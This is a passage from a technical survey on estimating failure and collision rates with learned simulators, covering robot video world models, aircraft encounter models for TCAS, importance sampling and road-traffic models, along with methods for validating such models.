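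The judge's errors account for only part of the underestimate. On LIBERO's Object tasks it correctly classified 95% of true successes, so perfect videos would have given a predicted success rate of about 68%, not 56%. Errors in the video probably explain most of the rest. A run succeeds only if every stage goes right, so an object that vanishes halfway through the video usually turns a success into a failure. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the overestimates occur because the network tends to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data.

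Rescaling the predictions would not solve this. The line through the first four rows is roughly

$$\text{predicted} = 1.24\times\text{true} - 0.40,$$

so a policy that never failed would appear to fail 16% of the time. A tester could use the line in reverse to correct the predictions for similar policies. For the policy with noise 0.1, the correction would raise the estimate from 50% to 73%, when the truth is 9%. Real trials can correct a biased simulator, but they have to include policies like the one in question.

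The spread of the tested policies also affects the correlation. If the true success rates have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the simulator adds independent errors with standard deviation $\epsilon$, the expected correlation is about

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}}.$$

When a simulator has errors of 5 points and the policies range from poor to excellent ($\sigma$ = 25 points), the correlation *r* is 0.98. For release candidates that differ by only about 3 points, the same simulator gives an *r* of 0.51. Developers usually need to choose between candidates this similar.

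Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* compares three policies on 17 tasks, and calculates correlations across tasks for each policy and across all 51 policy-task pairs. Both kinds of correlation are higher when the simulator correctly separates easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose policy A's real success rate is 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B's is 80% and 10%. A simulator that swaps the two policies' results gets a correlation of 0.96 over the four pairs, even though it ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks.

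### A correlation of 0.983

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement on absolute rates as well. They observed that robot recordings mostly show successes, so a world model learns little about failed grasps. They first trained on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. Next they altered the actions from successful runs, for example by opening the gripper too early. No video existed of the results, so they trained with two scores instead. One measured whether the generated arm followed the altered actions, and the other came from a vision-language model that checked for physical faults such as objects floating in the air. With the physical score alone, the network tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, which contain few such faults.

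The failure training seems to have helped with failures, though it was not the main source of the improvement. One test recovers the arm's actions from the generated video and compares them with the commanded ones. For OSCAR, an earlier world model, the error was 60% larger on failed runs than on successful ones. For the new model, it was 13% larger before the failure training and 2% larger after it.

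Tu and colleagues then compared six policies, each with the same 90 real sessions. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The only ranking error was a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only six policies. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution of policies, the 95% interval for *r* would be about 0.85 to 0.998. An average difference of 2.41 points is about two sessions in 90, but the number of wrongly predicted sessions may be larger because false successes and false failures cancel out in the total.

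A more serious limitation is that the test was apparently not closed-loop. For each session, the world model received the opening image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy does not seem to have reacted to generated frames. If the actions came from the real run, they also contain clues to its outcome. For example, a second reach for the same cup suggests that the first grasp missed. The result is strong evidence that the world model can predict the right outcome from a known sequence of actions, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a new policy, whose actions would depend on the generated images and any errors in them.

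### Policies unlike the tested ones

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that how well a simulator's policy rankings match real ones depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misjudge a controller that reaches new states, as the noisy versions of OpenVLA illustrate, or one that exploits a fault in the model.

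The second is greatest when developers train the policy inside a world model, as *World-Gymnast* does. Suppose the world model makes a cup jump into the gripper whenever the fingers close within two centimetres of it. Reinforcement learning will then favour careless grasps, which succeed in simulation and fail on the real robot. Testing the policy in the same world model cannot reveal this, just as a driving policy trained among copies of itself almost never collided until it drove among other traffic. *World-Gymnast* therefore also tests on AutoEval, a facility with real robot arms.

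*GigaWorld-1* provides wider evidence on the direction of the errors. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark of eight kinds of task from paired real and generated runs of policies in a closed loop. Many of the generated runs came from entries in a public competition. The competition models often overestimated success, because their videos looked plausible but did not show poor actions failing. Ma and colleagues' own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates, but they still list optimism about failures that involve contact as a problem for future work.

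Their headline improvement of 14.9% is in the average of six video measures, such as image quality and the path of the arm, over the strongest general-purpose video model. It is not a gain in predicting success. Over the best rival of any kind, the improvement is 11.6%. Ma and colleagues chose these six measures after checking many against human scores for how well each generated run matched the real one. Some measures correlated negatively with the human scores. Models with steadier backgrounds, for example, had lower human scores (*r* = −0.45), partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background.

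Generated video can also become less accurate as runs get longer. Over 40 seconds of video, the output of Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, stopped matching the scene almost at once. Its squared pixel error was 3.4 times as large in the second eight seconds as in the first, and 5.2 times as large in the last eight. The squared error of another model, Wan 2.1, was 2.5 times lower at the end when it kept the first frame and a summary of later ones in memory. The Veo runs stopped after eight seconds, before most of this drift would appear. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent runs of a minute or more as a goal not yet reached.

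### Invented objects and false contacts

In one video from the Veo study, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. In WorldGym's videos, an orange disappears and one object turns into another. Quevedo and colleagues suspect that the training data contain far fewer frames of the arm handling objects than of it simply moving.

Averaging the error over an image also gives little weight to such faults. A 20-by-20-pixel object covers only 0.6% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, so its disappearance barely changes the average. People's judgements of whether WorldGym's videos looked the same as the originals had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the squared pixel error. Measuring the error separately for the arm and each object helps to locate the fault.

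Contact is also difficult because the camera does not record grip force or friction. Whether a cup slips depends on both, so it can slip in one trial and hold in another that starts from an identical image. A good world model would generate both outcomes in the right proportions. Checking those proportions takes many real trials from nearly the same starting point, since a visual comparison with one recording only shows whether the model generated that particular outcome.

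Vision-language models are not yet a reliable check on contact either. In the *GigaWorld-1* study, their ratings of contact and force correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. Tu and colleagues used a newer model and specific yes-or-no questions, which may work better, but some faults could still pass both the training score and the final judge.

When real failures are rare, even a low rate of false failures is too high. Suppose the world model wrongly turns 1% of successful runs into failures. A policy that really fails once in 100,000 runs will then appear to fail in 1.001% of them, and one that fails ten times as often will appear to fail in 1.01%. To tell the two policies apart, a tester would have to know the rate of false failures to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. A person can review the simulated failures and discard the false ones, but would also need to check the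 simulated successes for failures the model left out.

### Generating only the camera image

A generative model can also replace only the camera, while ordinary equations describe the motion. In 2021, Sydney Katz and co-authors used this approach in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for formal verification of a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Existing verification tools could not handle every possible image because each pixel is a separate input.

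Katz and co-authors trained a generator *G* to turn the aircraft's state *s*, meaning its distance from the centre line and its heading, into a plausible image. A few extra numbers *z* account for other variation in the picture. Joining the generator to the controller $\pi$ gives

$$a = \pi\big(G(s,z)\big),$$

a network with only a handful of inputs. A verification tool can bound its output for a whole range of states and every permitted *z*, and the equations of motion then give all the states that the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this calculation, they proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre, for every image that the generator could produce.

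Unrealistic extra images do not invalidate the proof, though they make it harder to complete. The proof does not cover plausible images that the generator cannot produce, so Katz and co-authors also measured how well the generator covered the range of plausible images. High average coverage is not enough. If the generator covers 99% of recorded images and the other 1% all show low sun on a wet runway, the aircraft could spend a whole taxi run in conditions the proof does not cover.

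Recent driving simulators divide the work in a similar way, though for testing rather than proof. The survey of video models describes OmniDreams, which generates sensor data during a run inside a simulator called AlpaSim, while other parts of AlpaSim handle the traffic and the physics. The simulator therefore stores the position of every car, and a program can detect a collision without judging a video. The generated image still has to agree with those positions. If it leaves out a simulated pedestrian, the car will drive on and the test will record a failure that the camera model caused. The tester can find this error by comparing the image with the pedestrian's stored position, which a pure video model does not provide.

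## Collision rates from models of recorded air and road traffic

Aviation regulators have relied on learned traffic models for longer than most regulators. Since the mid-1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Before the United States made TCAS compulsory, several organisations tested it on millions of simulated encounters generated by an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft fly when they come close to one another.

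In *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace these models back to 1984, when the research organisation MITRE built one from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites. That model represented only vertical motion. With so few recordings, a type that made up one in 560 encounters had a 5% chance of not appearing in the data.

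### From radar tracks to encounters

Later American studies use a much larger model. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) builds it from nine months of data from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. "Correlated" means that both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control, so a controller's instructions may have affected both paths. A separate uncorrelated model covers aircraft that meet by chance, and draws each path independently.

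A program searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close enough to trigger something like a TCAS alert. A coarse filter found 5,156,995 candidates, and stricter tests left 943,386. Removing pairs in which both pilots were flying under visual flight rules left 599,794. The team then discarded 125,003 formation flights, 51,984 encounters in airspace reserved for special uses such as military exercises, and 10,940 parallel landings, which left 411,867 encounters. The filters matter because two aircraft drifting together by accident can look like a formation, and TCAS handles slow convergence badly.

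The radars update each position every 5 to 12 seconds, and transponders round altitude to the nearest 100 feet. To remove the rounding, the team averaged altitudes using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, then interpolated to one-second steps. This averaging also flattens short manoeuvres. If an aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute for ten seconds between stretches of level flight, its steepest climb after averaging is about 520 feet per minute. Sudden manoeuvres by the other aircraft are hard for a collision avoidance system to follow, so the model probably makes the system's task somewhat too easy.

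### Two Bayesian networks

Sixteen variables describe an encounter, including the altitude layer, the airspace class, each aircraft's speed, turn rate and vertical rate, the angle at which the paths meet, and the horizontal and vertical miss distances. When their values are sorted into bins, there are about 450 billion possible combinations, or roughly a million for every recorded encounter, so no table of counts could cover them.

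A Bayesian network reduces the problem by letting each variable depend directly on only a few others, its parents:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_{16}) = \prod_{i=1}^{16} p\big(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\big).$$

One network describes how an encounter begins and how close the aircraft will pass. A second network gives the probability of each vertical rate and turn rate in the next second. For example, the next vertical rate depends on the present one and the altitude layer. No arrow in the second network connects the two aircraft, so their paths are related only through how the encounter is set up, and neither aircraft reacts to the other after that.

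The data also decide which arrows to include. Each candidate network gets a score based on the probability of the recordings, averaged over all its possible parameter values. For a yes-or-no variable with a uniform prior, a particular record with *m* yeses in *n* cases has the average probability

$$\frac{m!\,(n-m)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

Suppose there are eight encounters, four in each of two kinds of airspace, and an aircraft turns in half of them. If it turns in two of the four encounters in each airspace, a network without an arrow from airspace to turning scores 1/630, and one with the arrow scores 1/900. The score is lower with the arrow because it adds a parameter without improving the fit. If the aircraft instead turns in all four encounters in one airspace and none in the other, adding the arrow raises the score from 1/630 to 1/25.

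There are far too many networks to score them all, so the program improved a single network step by step, with at most five parents per variable. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the best network found for the uncorrelated model has 9,296 parameters. A network with every possible arrow would need 7,651,840. However, the score depends on all the encounters, most of which are harmless, so an arrow that matters only in the last seconds before a collision would hardly change it.

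Once the arrows are fixed, each parameter is a ratio of counts, with a pseudocount of 1 added for each outcome. In the lowest altitude layer, the data for the higher aircraft contain about 7.7 million seconds of nearly level flight, and the aircraft began to climb or descend by the next second in 0.34% of them. At that rate, a level aircraft has an 85% chance of staying level throughout a 50-second encounter.

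The pseudocounts have more effect where data are scarce. Above 29,000 feet, the recordings contain 3,133 seconds in which the higher aircraft climbed at more than 3,000 feet per minute. One second later, its climb rate was always in the same bin or the one just below. With the pseudocounts, about one in twenty exits from that bin is a jump that never occurred in the data, sometimes straight to a steep descent. The simulator treats the sampled rates as targets for a model of the aircraft's motion, which should soften such jumps.

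### Building an encounter backwards

To generate an encounter, the computer first draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class given that layer, and so on through the network. It picks a random value within each bin it draws, except that a bin containing zero always gives exactly zero. The model therefore treats an aircraft descending at 300 feet per minute as level, although it would lose 200 feet in 40 seconds.

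The second network then supplies 50 seconds of turns and climbs for each aircraft. The computer simulates the two paths separately, then rotates and shifts them so that the aircraft are closest after 40 seconds, at the sampled angle and distance. Fixing the closest point first guarantees that the miss distances follow the recorded distribution, whatever turns and climbs the aircraft make.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared simulated encounters with recorded ones on features they had not modelled. The two aircraft cross in altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Slow convergence occurs in 0.34% of the recordings and 0.56% of the simulations. They consider the simulations realistic. Both differences are small in absolute terms but too large to be sampling noise. The model generates about 65% too many encounters with slow convergence, which probably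 makes the test a little harder for TCAS.

### The risk ratio

The tester simulates each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system and counts near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{near collision} \mid \text{encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{near collision} \mid \text{encounter, without it})}.$$

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulation results in which TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.125), and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews obey it (roughly 0.016).

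Multiplying the probability of a near collision per encounter by the number of encounters per flight hour gives the near-collision rate. The 2008 data contain 406,728 encounters in 18.2 million flight hours outside special airspace, or one every 45 hours (the report gives 48). If one in 500 encounters led to a near collision without TCAS, near collisions would occur about once every 22,000 flight hours, or once every 1.4 million hours with TCAS on both aircraft.

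A ratio is less sensitive to errors in the model than a rate. If the model generates twice as many near collisions as it should in every kind of encounter, the ratio stays the same. An error in the *mix* of encounters does change it, because

$$RR = \sum_k w_k\, r_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of near collisions without the system that come from encounters of type *k*, and $r_k$ is the risk ratio for that type. Suppose TCAS prevents 99% of near collisions in ordinary encounters but only half in difficult ones. If difficult encounters account for 2% of the near collisions without TCAS, the risk ratio is 0.020. If they account for 4%, it is 0.030, half as much again.

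The "without TCAS" case may be biased, because many of the recorded aircraft were already carrying TCAS and some of their avoidance manoeuvres are in the data as ordinary flying. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from the radar tracks which pilots were responding to a TCAS instruction, so they kept these encounters in the data. They expected little bias because American pilots seldom responded to the instructions. Any bias probably makes flying without TCAS look safer than it is, which would understate the system's benefit.

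### Importance sampling

Most sampled encounters are harmless, so plain simulation wastes nearly all its runs. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability density for an encounter *x*, and $F(x)$ the probability that it ends in a near collision. With *N* encounters drawn from a density *q* that favours dangerous ones, the importance-sampling estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

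The estimate is right on average, since

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[F\,\frac{p}{q}\right] = \int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

provided that *q* is above zero wherever a near collision is possible.

For TCAS, Kochenderfer and colleagues suggest a *q* that changes only the distributions of the horizontal and vertical miss distances. In their example, 95% of the horizontal distances are below 500 feet and the vertical distances average 500 feet. About 17% of the sampled encounters would be near collisions if nobody took avoiding action. This *q* suits TCAS because TCAS orders only climbs and descents, which have little effect on the horizontal distance. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, also orders turns. Those turns could make a wide pass a close one, so a test of ACAS Xu should sample more wide passes.

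Plain simulation needs about 10 million runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%. If *q* makes 17% of runs fail and all the failures have the same weight, about 490 runs are enough.

In practice the weights vary, and a poor *q* can give a misleading estimate. Suppose two kinds of failure contribute equally to the risk, and *q* generates the first kind often but the second only once in a million runs. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing the second kind completely. If it does, the estimate will be about half the true risk, with a narrow error bar that doesn't reveal the error.

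Even a perfect *q* cannot correct the learned distribution. If the real density is $p^*$ and the real failure probability is $P^*$, the total error is

$$\hat P - P^* = \Big(\hat P - \int F\,p\,dx\Big) + \int F\,(p - p^*)\,dx.$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The second part contains neither $N$ nor $q$, so more runs narrow the error bar without reducing this part of the error.

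To see how much this matters, the tester can replace *p* in the formula for the weights with another plausible density, such as one drawn from the posterior, and recompute the estimate from the same runs. This works as long as *q* covers the failures that the new density makes likely and one of the densities tried is close to the truth.

### Pilots who don't obey

TCAS only gives instructions, so its benefit depends on how pilots respond. Its logic assumes that they respond after five seconds, while the designers of ACAS X modelled the delay as a probability distribution. Simulations have commonly used the same response model for every encounter. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that this practice may underestimate the collision risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond. They used radar recordings of TCAS encounters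 to build a network in which the response depends on the encounter.

Suppose, for example, that two kinds of encounter are equally common. Pilots obey the instruction 95% of the time in the first kind and 45% in the second, perhaps because in the second they can see the other aircraft and think it is safe. Ignoring the instruction leads to a near collision 0.1% of the time in the first kind and 0.3% in the second, and obeying always prevents one. The true risk is 0.085% per encounter. A simulator that uses the average response rate of 70% for both kinds gives 0.06%, which is too low by almost a third.

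Two crews can also affect each other. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee, 2011) combines a Bayesian network with game theory, so that the pilots' choices depend on what they expect of each other. Lee uses the model to explore instructions to turn. TCAS does not give these instructions, so recordings of TCAS encounters could not show how pilots would respond to them.

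In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. An encounter model in which pilots always follow TCAS assigns that accident a probability of zero.

### From simulation to approval

TCAS can reverse an instruction, for example from climb to descend, if an encounter gets worse. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe how European analysts found that this ability was limited, and how a working group of RTCA, the American standards body for avionics, measured the effect of a correction. Flight Safety Foundation's *Upgrading TCAS* (2008) describes a European project that urged airlines and regulators to adopt two improvements quickly. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, then assessed the new version with the 2008 encounter model. Millions of encounters simulated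 before TCAS entered service had not settled how reversals should work. According to the 2009 report's summary, the old reversal rules rested partly on engineering judgement and had to be re-examined after experience in service.

ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a table of scores for each possible instruction in each situation. A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision, using a simple model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the designers repeatedly tested the table in simulation and adjusted it. If they used the same encounter model to tune the system and to judge it, an error in that model could have affected both the table and its test results.

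Flight tests partly protect against this. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, which the team used to check and update the simulator. A nine-month trial on ordinary flights then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking. Neither test could measure the risk of a near collision, because the scripted encounters had to keep the aircraft safely apart and near collisions are too rare on ordinary flights.

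The designers present their simulation results to committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions, and other groups often repeat the evaluation. Once the committees agree, RTCA and its European counterpart publish a standard, which regulators use to approve individual products. After approval, each aircraft broadcasts a message whenever its system gives an instruction, so analysts can keep looking for faults.

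### Low altitudes and unseen aircraft

Drones fly at altitudes where the 2008 models have little or no data. The correlated model excludes encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground, and the uncorrelated model goes no lower than 500 feet. Newer models use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own satellite positions, and reach down to 50 feet. Weinert, Underhill and colleagues processed 3.9 billion of these broadcasts from a volunteer network and trained the models on more than 250,000 flight hours (*Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment*, 2020). All the data come from Mondays, so weekend leisure flying is probably underrepresented.

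In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) tested whether one encounter model could substitute for another. They generated a million three-minute paths from each model and measured how often the paths fell into the same bins. The table compares the older radar model with the new helicopter model for aircraft flying under visual flight rules.

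| What they compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Altitude and airspace class at the start | 50% |
| Speed and altitude at the start | 50% |
| Acceleration and speed at the start | 78% |
| Turn rate and vertical rate at the start | 93% |
| Acceleration during flight | 88% |
| Vertical rate during flight | 93% |
| Turn rate during flight | 95% |

Helicopters manoeuvre much like other light aircraft, but they fly lower and slower. More than half the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with less than a quarter of the observations for any other model. Underhill and Weinert conclude that the models are not interchangeable, and that a system for low altitudes should meet its requirements with each relevant model separately. This also avoids guessing how common each type of aircraft is.

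The 85% threshold for significant similarity was chosen by judgement, and models whose overlap exceeds it may still differ greatly in how often rare events occur. If overlap means the shared area of two histograms, an overlap of 90% corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.1. A steep dive could be a hundred times as common in one model as in the other, at 1% against 0.01%, and lower the overlap by only about one percentage point.

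Aircraft without transponders are harder still to model, because radar gives only their horizontal position. The older models represent them with aircraft that fly by visual rules and do have a transponder. Kochenderfer and colleagues consider this reasonable for much of the traffic, but not for most balloons, gliders and ultralights. For conventional aircraft, earlier work supported the substitution by comparing the model with radar tracks of aircraft without transponders. Underhill and Weinert could not repeat that comparison with the volunteer data. They found that the new model for single-engine aircraft closely matches the old radar model, and therefore assume that it can represent similar aircraft without transponders. But both models were fitted only to aircraft with transponders, so their agreement is weak evidence about aircraft without them.

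There is no air-taxi traffic to record yet, so *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019) proposes building the model from experts' preferences. This can give plausible encounters, but experts cannot check how often each one would occur without recorded traffic. The encounters must also suit the function under test. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out that an encounter designed to trigger collision avoidance may be useless for testing a system that should keep aircraft well apart.

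### Crash rates on the road

Road researchers have used the same two steps, learning how traffic behaves and then sampling rare dangerous events. O'Kelly and co-authors (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system on a simulated motorway. They learned the other drivers' behaviour from recordings by adversarial imitation, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. To find the sampling distribution *q*, they simulated a batch of runs, shifted *q* towards the most dangerous ones and repeated. This cross-entropy method needed between a twentieth and a half as many runs as plain simulation.

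The estimated collision rate is a probability under the learned traffic model. Adversarial imitation steers the simulated drivers away from crashes that are absent from the recordings, so the model is least trustworthy in dangerous situations, which importance sampling oversamples.

Long drives with many cars are also difficult, because a run's weight is a product over all its steps. Suppose each of 1,000 steps multiplies the weight by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 0.01. The average squared weight is then $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and a million weighted runs are equivalent to only about 48 ordinary ones. If *q* differs from *p* at just ten steps, the million runs are equivalent to about 905,000.

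Feng and co-authors (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, use this. Their simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and depart from the learned distribution only at critical moments, when a manoeuvre could lead to a crash. They remove the uncritical moments from the training data so that the network learns only from the critical ones. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks, with computer-generated traffic fed into its software, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the method overlooks a critical moment, the weight for that moment is 1, so the result is still correct on average for the learned traffic, but more runs are needed to reach it.

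*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan et al., 2023) focuses on the traffic model itself. One neural network generates movements for all the cars, and a second corrects those that would cause a crash. A component called the conflict critic lets some of the dangerous movements through, so that crashes happen at realistic frequencies. In simulations of a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the crash rate, the types and severity of crashes, and the pattern of near misses were all close to those recorded.

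This is the most direct comparison with real accidents among these studies. Agreement on the total crash rate is partly built in, because the critic is meant to reproduce real frequencies. Agreement on quantities not used in tuning is stronger evidence. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, so it does not show how often they would hit an automated car that brakes earlier than they expect. Schofield and colleagues found that some traffic models become less realistic when something else controls even one of the cars.

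Later work has aimed for wider coverage. Sun, Yan and co-authors (2025) present *TeraSim*, an open-source simulator meant to find unknown hazards and estimate crash rates. It can be connected to other companies' driving software. General-purpose traffic models are much further from realistic crash rates, as Wang and colleagues' collision counts showed. Importance sampling would estimate such a model's crash rate very efficiently, but that rate would still differ from the rate in real traffic.

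### Air and road compared

Aviation has far more data for its purpose than driving does. The 2008 model was built from 24 million flight hours, about 20,000 times the length of the Waymo training scenes. Those hours were recorded by a national radar network rather than by sensors on one of the vehicles. Companies with large fleets hold much more driving data than they publish, but outsiders cannot use it to check their models.

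Aircraft are also easier to predict than cars. They follow published procedures and controllers' instructions, and most fly straight and level for most of an encounter. The encounter model covers less than a minute, so it can be useful without modelling how each pilot reacts to the other. The same simplification for road traffic is log replay, where other cars repeat their recorded movements, and it fails within seconds if the tested car brakes. In aviation, the simplification works least well where pilots must look out for one another, as they do near small airfields.

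Collision rates from road traffic models are easier to check against real accidents than those from air traffic models. Katz and colleagues put the rate for airliners at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, which at present traffic means one in almost nine years. If only one collision occurs in some period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.03 to 5.6, a factor of more than 200. The record is therefore too sparse to confirm that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of 8 or 62. The fall in collisions since 1970 also reflects better radar, training and air traffic control, as well as any effect of TCAS. Car crashes are common enough that a few years of records from one busy junction can expose a bad traffic model.

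Light aircraft collide most often, about once in 4 million flight hours in the United States, so they would allow a better check of modelled collision rates. But they often fly low and under visual flight rules, and some carry no transponder, so the encounter models have the least data about them.

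## Testing a learned model and correcting its bias

Testers can use crash records from a busy junction to expose a bad traffic model, but they have no comparable record for most learned models, so they rely on four kinds of test instead. The easiest is to measure the probability the model assigns to recordings that were not used to fit it. Testers can also check the model's error bars, compare simulated with recorded behaviour, and compare whole runs that include the system under test. The last comes closest to testing the safety claim and takes the most effort.

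### Likelihood on held-out recordings

The tester sets aside some recordings before fitting the model, then computes their average log-likelihood under the fitted model. The tester can use this score to detect overfitting and rank candidate models. Frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Setting aside all recordings from certain drivers, days or towns avoids this.

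The average gives little weight to rare events in testing, just as it does in fitting. In the earlier example, one gust in 1,000 comes from a much wider distribution. A held-out set of 1,000 gusts has a 37% chance of containing none from that distribution, and the test would then not reveal the bad fit.

A higher held-out likelihood does not guarantee better decisions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then had a controller plan with each one. Models with higher likelihood on recordings of expert runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data spread over the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward. When they tracked individual cart models through training, the reward peaked and then fell while the held-out likelihood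 was still slowly improving.

In another experiment, a search changed only the output layer of a good model's network, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller do worse without lowering the model's likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. Most of the drop in reward came from a small change in the predictions around a single moment of the run.

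Later work treats this mismatch as a general problem. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies and reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with how good the resulting actions are. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) offers one remedy, which is to train the model and the controller together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. This may be a good way to build a controller, but the resulting model is unsuitable for testing it. Because the model is trained to increase the controller's reward, its runs would be poor evidence of how often the controller fails.

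### Calibration of predicted intervals

To test calibration, the tester takes each held-out outcome and computes the probability that the model gave to any smaller value. For a calibrated model, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many lie near 0 and 1, the model has too little noise. Extreme outcomes matter most for safety and have the least data. If a model implies that one outcome in 10,000 exceeds some limit, the tester needs tens of thousands of held-out outcomes to expect even a few beyond it.

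A model that is calibrated at one step may not be calibrated over many. In the earlier example of persistent position errors, a model that draws each error independently passes a one-step check because its 95% intervals for single errors are correct. But its 95% interval for the average of 25 successive errors contains the real average only 42% of the time. The tester should therefore check intervals for the quantities the controller uses, over the periods for which it uses them.

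### Comparing simulated and recorded behaviour

Testers can also run the model freely and compare statistics of the simulated traffic, such as the distribution of speeds, with the same statistics from the recordings. This can reveal drift that one-step tests miss, because each step builds on the model's earlier output and errors can accumulate. The result depends heavily on which statistics are chosen.

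Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested eight models of motorway drivers. Three were rule-based, three were networks trained on recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. For each model, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between simulated and recorded distributions of speed, acceleration, gap and relative speed, then averaged the four divergences. A lower average means a closer match.

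| Driver model | Average divergence | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cloned network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Random | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Random, wider steering | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |
| Cloned network with Gaussian mixture | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Cloned network with attention | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Gipps rules | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß rules | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM rules | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |

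The five models that match the recordings best are also the only ones that crash repeatedly, and two of them drive at random. Separate histograms of speed and gap cannot show whether a car slows down when the gap closes. The rule-based cars probably score worse because they drive too uniformly. Including the crash rate among the statistics would have led a tester to reject the five models that crash.

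Jiang and colleagues then trained a driving policy in traffic simulated by each model, and tested every policy against a second set of models fitted to other recordings. The best training traffic came from the cloned network with the 63% crash rate, and choosing the model by average divergence led to the same network. In a second task, where a robot takes an object from a person's hand, choosing by the same measure led to the worst of six models. No measure they tried was reliable across both tasks. The results of some measures depended on technical details, such as the size of the network that compressed the trajectories before the comparison.

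A driver model can be useful for training without being accurate, since crash-prone traffic may teach a policy to be careful while making any estimate of the policy's crash rate worthless. The policies also never interacted with real people. Still, the table gives a clear reason not to accept a driver model just because its histograms look right.

### Closed-loop tests for the intended use

A model need not be accurate everywhere if the controller visits only some situations. Bansal, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Specific Validation of Data-Driven Models*, therefore compare the real system and the model only on the intended tasks, with the controller in the loop. If *p* describes the task, $x_0$ the starting state and $\pi_p$ the controller, the quantity to bound is

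$$d^* = \max_{p,\,x_0}\; d\big(\xi_{\text{real}}(x_0,\pi_p),\;\xi_{\text{model}}(x_0,\pi_p)\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the path that results and *d* measures whatever matters for the task. The model passes if $d^*$ is below a tolerance set in advance.

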